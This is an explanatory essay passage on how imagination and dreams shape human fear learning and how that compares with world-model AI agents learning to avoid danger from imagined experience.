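*Attenuating Neural Threat Expression with Imagination* (Reddan, Wager and Schiller, 2018) tested whether imagining a threat changes how people respond to the real one. According to CU Boulder's *Your brain on imagination*, 68 people learned to associate a sound with an uncomfortable electric shock. The researchers then stopped the shocks and divided the participants into three groups. One group heard the sound repeatedly, another imagined hearing it, and the third imagined birdsong and rain.

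When the participants later heard the real sound, the group that had heard it before and the group that had imagined it showed similarly reduced brain and skin responses to the threat. The group that had imagined birds and rain, a pleasant distraction, still responded with fear, so the content of the imagined experience mattered.

Later experiments qualify this result. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex activity during extinction recall suggests successful extinction learning* (2026) suggests that imagined exposure may be weaker than real exposure and need more repetitions. In *Stage 2 Registered Report* (2025), participants lost a learned fear by thinking about the cue, but the fear returned later the same day. The method worked about as well for participants with aphantasia, who have little or no visual imagery. Imagination evidently doesn't have to be visual to change a fear, just as an agent's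 world model can predict compact states or descriptions in words.

Participants in the 2018 study learned about the threat from real shocks, and imagination only weakened their response, so the study doesn't show that people can learn about a new danger by imagining it. Even their learning that the sound was now safe relied partly on real experience, because they imagined the sound but actually received no shock. If the researchers had secretly left the shock connected to the real sound, participants could have practised in the same way, lost the same fear and then received a shock when they heard it.

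### Imagination can also create a fear

The closest human counterpart to learning from imagined violations is an experiment by Panitz and Mueller (2026), in *Imagery-based fear conditioning enhances the late positive potential*. They taught 24 students to imagine a barely tolerable shock to the forearm when they saw one coloured shape, to imagine a mild vibration when they saw a second, and to think of nothing in particular when they saw a third. The students then saw three faces 20 times each, and one of the shapes followed each face 80% of the time. Another 24 students saw the same faces but received real shocks and vibrations.

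The students who only imagined shocks rated the face that preceded them as more frightening than the other two faces. That face also produced a stronger late positive potential, a brain response linked to attention to emotionally important things. But it didn't make them sweat more, though it did for students who received real shocks. Panitz and Mueller suggest that the body prepares for fight or flight only when it expects a threat from outside.

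The researchers describe the two groups' fear ratings as comparable, but the evidence for this is inconclusive. The standardised effect on fear ratings, relative to the face paired with a vibration, was 0.71 for imagined shocks and 1.43 for real ones. The difference between the groups wasn't significant (p = 0.075), and a Bayesian analysis favoured neither a difference nor its absence. The evidence for similar brain responses is stronger, although they chose the time window for that analysis after inspecting the data.

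Fear can also pass between imagination and perception. Burleigh and Greening (2023), in *Fear in the mind's eye*, had 27 people imagine a cue and followed it with a real mild shock, which taught them to fear the imagined cue. *Fear in the Theater of the Mind* reports three experiments in which fear of an imagined object carried over to the matching object when people saw it. Similarly, what an agent learns about danger in its world model needs to carry over to its real surroundings.

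But the face in Panitz and Mueller's experiment was harmless. Imagining shocks gave the students no information about it, and they became afraid of it because the experimenters chose what they imagined and when. The experiment therefore shows that imagined harm can change how people respond to something, but it doesn't show that the change makes them safer.

### Do dreams rehearse danger?

Researchers sometimes call an agent's imagined trajectories dreams, and one theory holds that human dreams serve a similar purpose. The psychologist Antti Revonsuo proposed that dreaming evolved because it let our ancestors rehearse dangerous events safely. According to *Prodromal dreams* (2025), this threat simulation theory holds that dreamers practise both recognising threats faster and responding to them.

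*Dream content and slow waves benefit prey against predator* (2026) summarises the evidence for the theory. Threats are more frequent and severe in dreams than in waking life, and they mostly target the dreamer, who tends to react defensively. Traumatised children in war regions dream of more threats than children in more peaceful places, and during the Covid-19 pandemic people dreamed more about contamination and cleanliness.

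Critics reply that only a small percentage of dreams contain realistic threats, and that dreamers rarely deal with them successfully. *Metaphor and hyperassociativity* adds that when researchers sample dreams systematically and have dreamers rate their own emotions, the ratings are more balanced than the theory implies. A simpler explanation, the continuity hypothesis, is that dreams reflect whatever concerns people while they are awake, which would also explain why children in a war dream about danger. *Dreaming during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which supports threat simulation, notes that researchers often treat a version of this hypothesis as the default. The dream researcher William Domhoff also describes dreams as simulations, but according to *Constructive episodic simulation in dreams*, he does not claim that they prepare people for the future.

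Ha and Schmidhuber's agent learned useful behaviour from imagined deaths in an unrealistically erratic game, which is a reason not to give some of these criticisms too much weight. Dreams could be useful practice even if they are unrealistic and the dreamer fails to escape. But the agent shows only that such practice can work in principle, since nobody knows whether the sleeping brain learns from imagined failures in the same way.

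Researchers can train an agent entirely in imagination and then test it in reality, but the theory about dreams has not had a comparable test. Researchers would have to show that dreaming about a threat makes people better at avoiding it, not just that they dream about threats often. The 2026 study begins to address this by relating dreams to performance in a video game in which players face each other as predator and prey.

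### Where people and agents differ

Both people and agents build imagined futures from past experience. Wu and colleagues' rats knew the track, and Wise and colleagues' participants had learned the map. The argument about the two corridors also applies to people, but they have usually seen many other corridors and can draw on that experience.

Agents can forget rare dangers, as the Pong agent did. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that after people received feedback on a choice, their brains replayed more strongly the paths that they had recently visited less often. The researchers interpret this as a way to preserve memories. The balanced training data that Gorbov and colleagues gave their classifier serves a similar purpose.

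Human imagination can also be confidently wrong, and avoidance can keep people from discovering the error. Panitz and Mueller give the example of a person who imagines a dog attacking whenever they see one, and who gradually comes to fear the park where dogs walk. If the person then stays away from the park, they miss the harmless visits that might correct the fear. Similarly, if the robot that mistook a polished black floor for a hole avoids the floor, it misses the experience that might correct its mistake.

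Besides their own bad experiences, people learn to fear things from warnings and from watching others, sources of information that many artificial agents lack. A skater can stay off a frozen lake because of a sign, without having seen anyone fall through the ice. Many of the robots and game-playing agents described above can't read such a sign, because their world models learn only from recorded states and actions. Agents based on language models can use a written warning, as the SEAM tests showed, though not reliably.

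Training on dashcam videos of crashes resembles learning by watching others, but the driving model needed thousands of clips. A child who sees another child burn a hand on a stove may need only one example. However, the child can draw on earlier experience, and one who has been burned before already knows what the other child's cry means. *Neurophysiological basis of experience influence in observational fear*, a description of a research project, notes that an individual's own bad experiences strongly influence how much fear it shows when it sees another in fear.

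The largest difference is that people have their own sense of what counts as harm. Panitz and Mueller didn't have to mark the imagined shock as harmful, because the students found it more unpleasant to imagine than the vibration. This sense is incomplete. Nobody can feel that carbon monoxide is poisonous, for example, so people need a warning or a detector. But a world model has no such sense, so a person, a cost signal, a rule or another model has to mark a burn as something to avoid.
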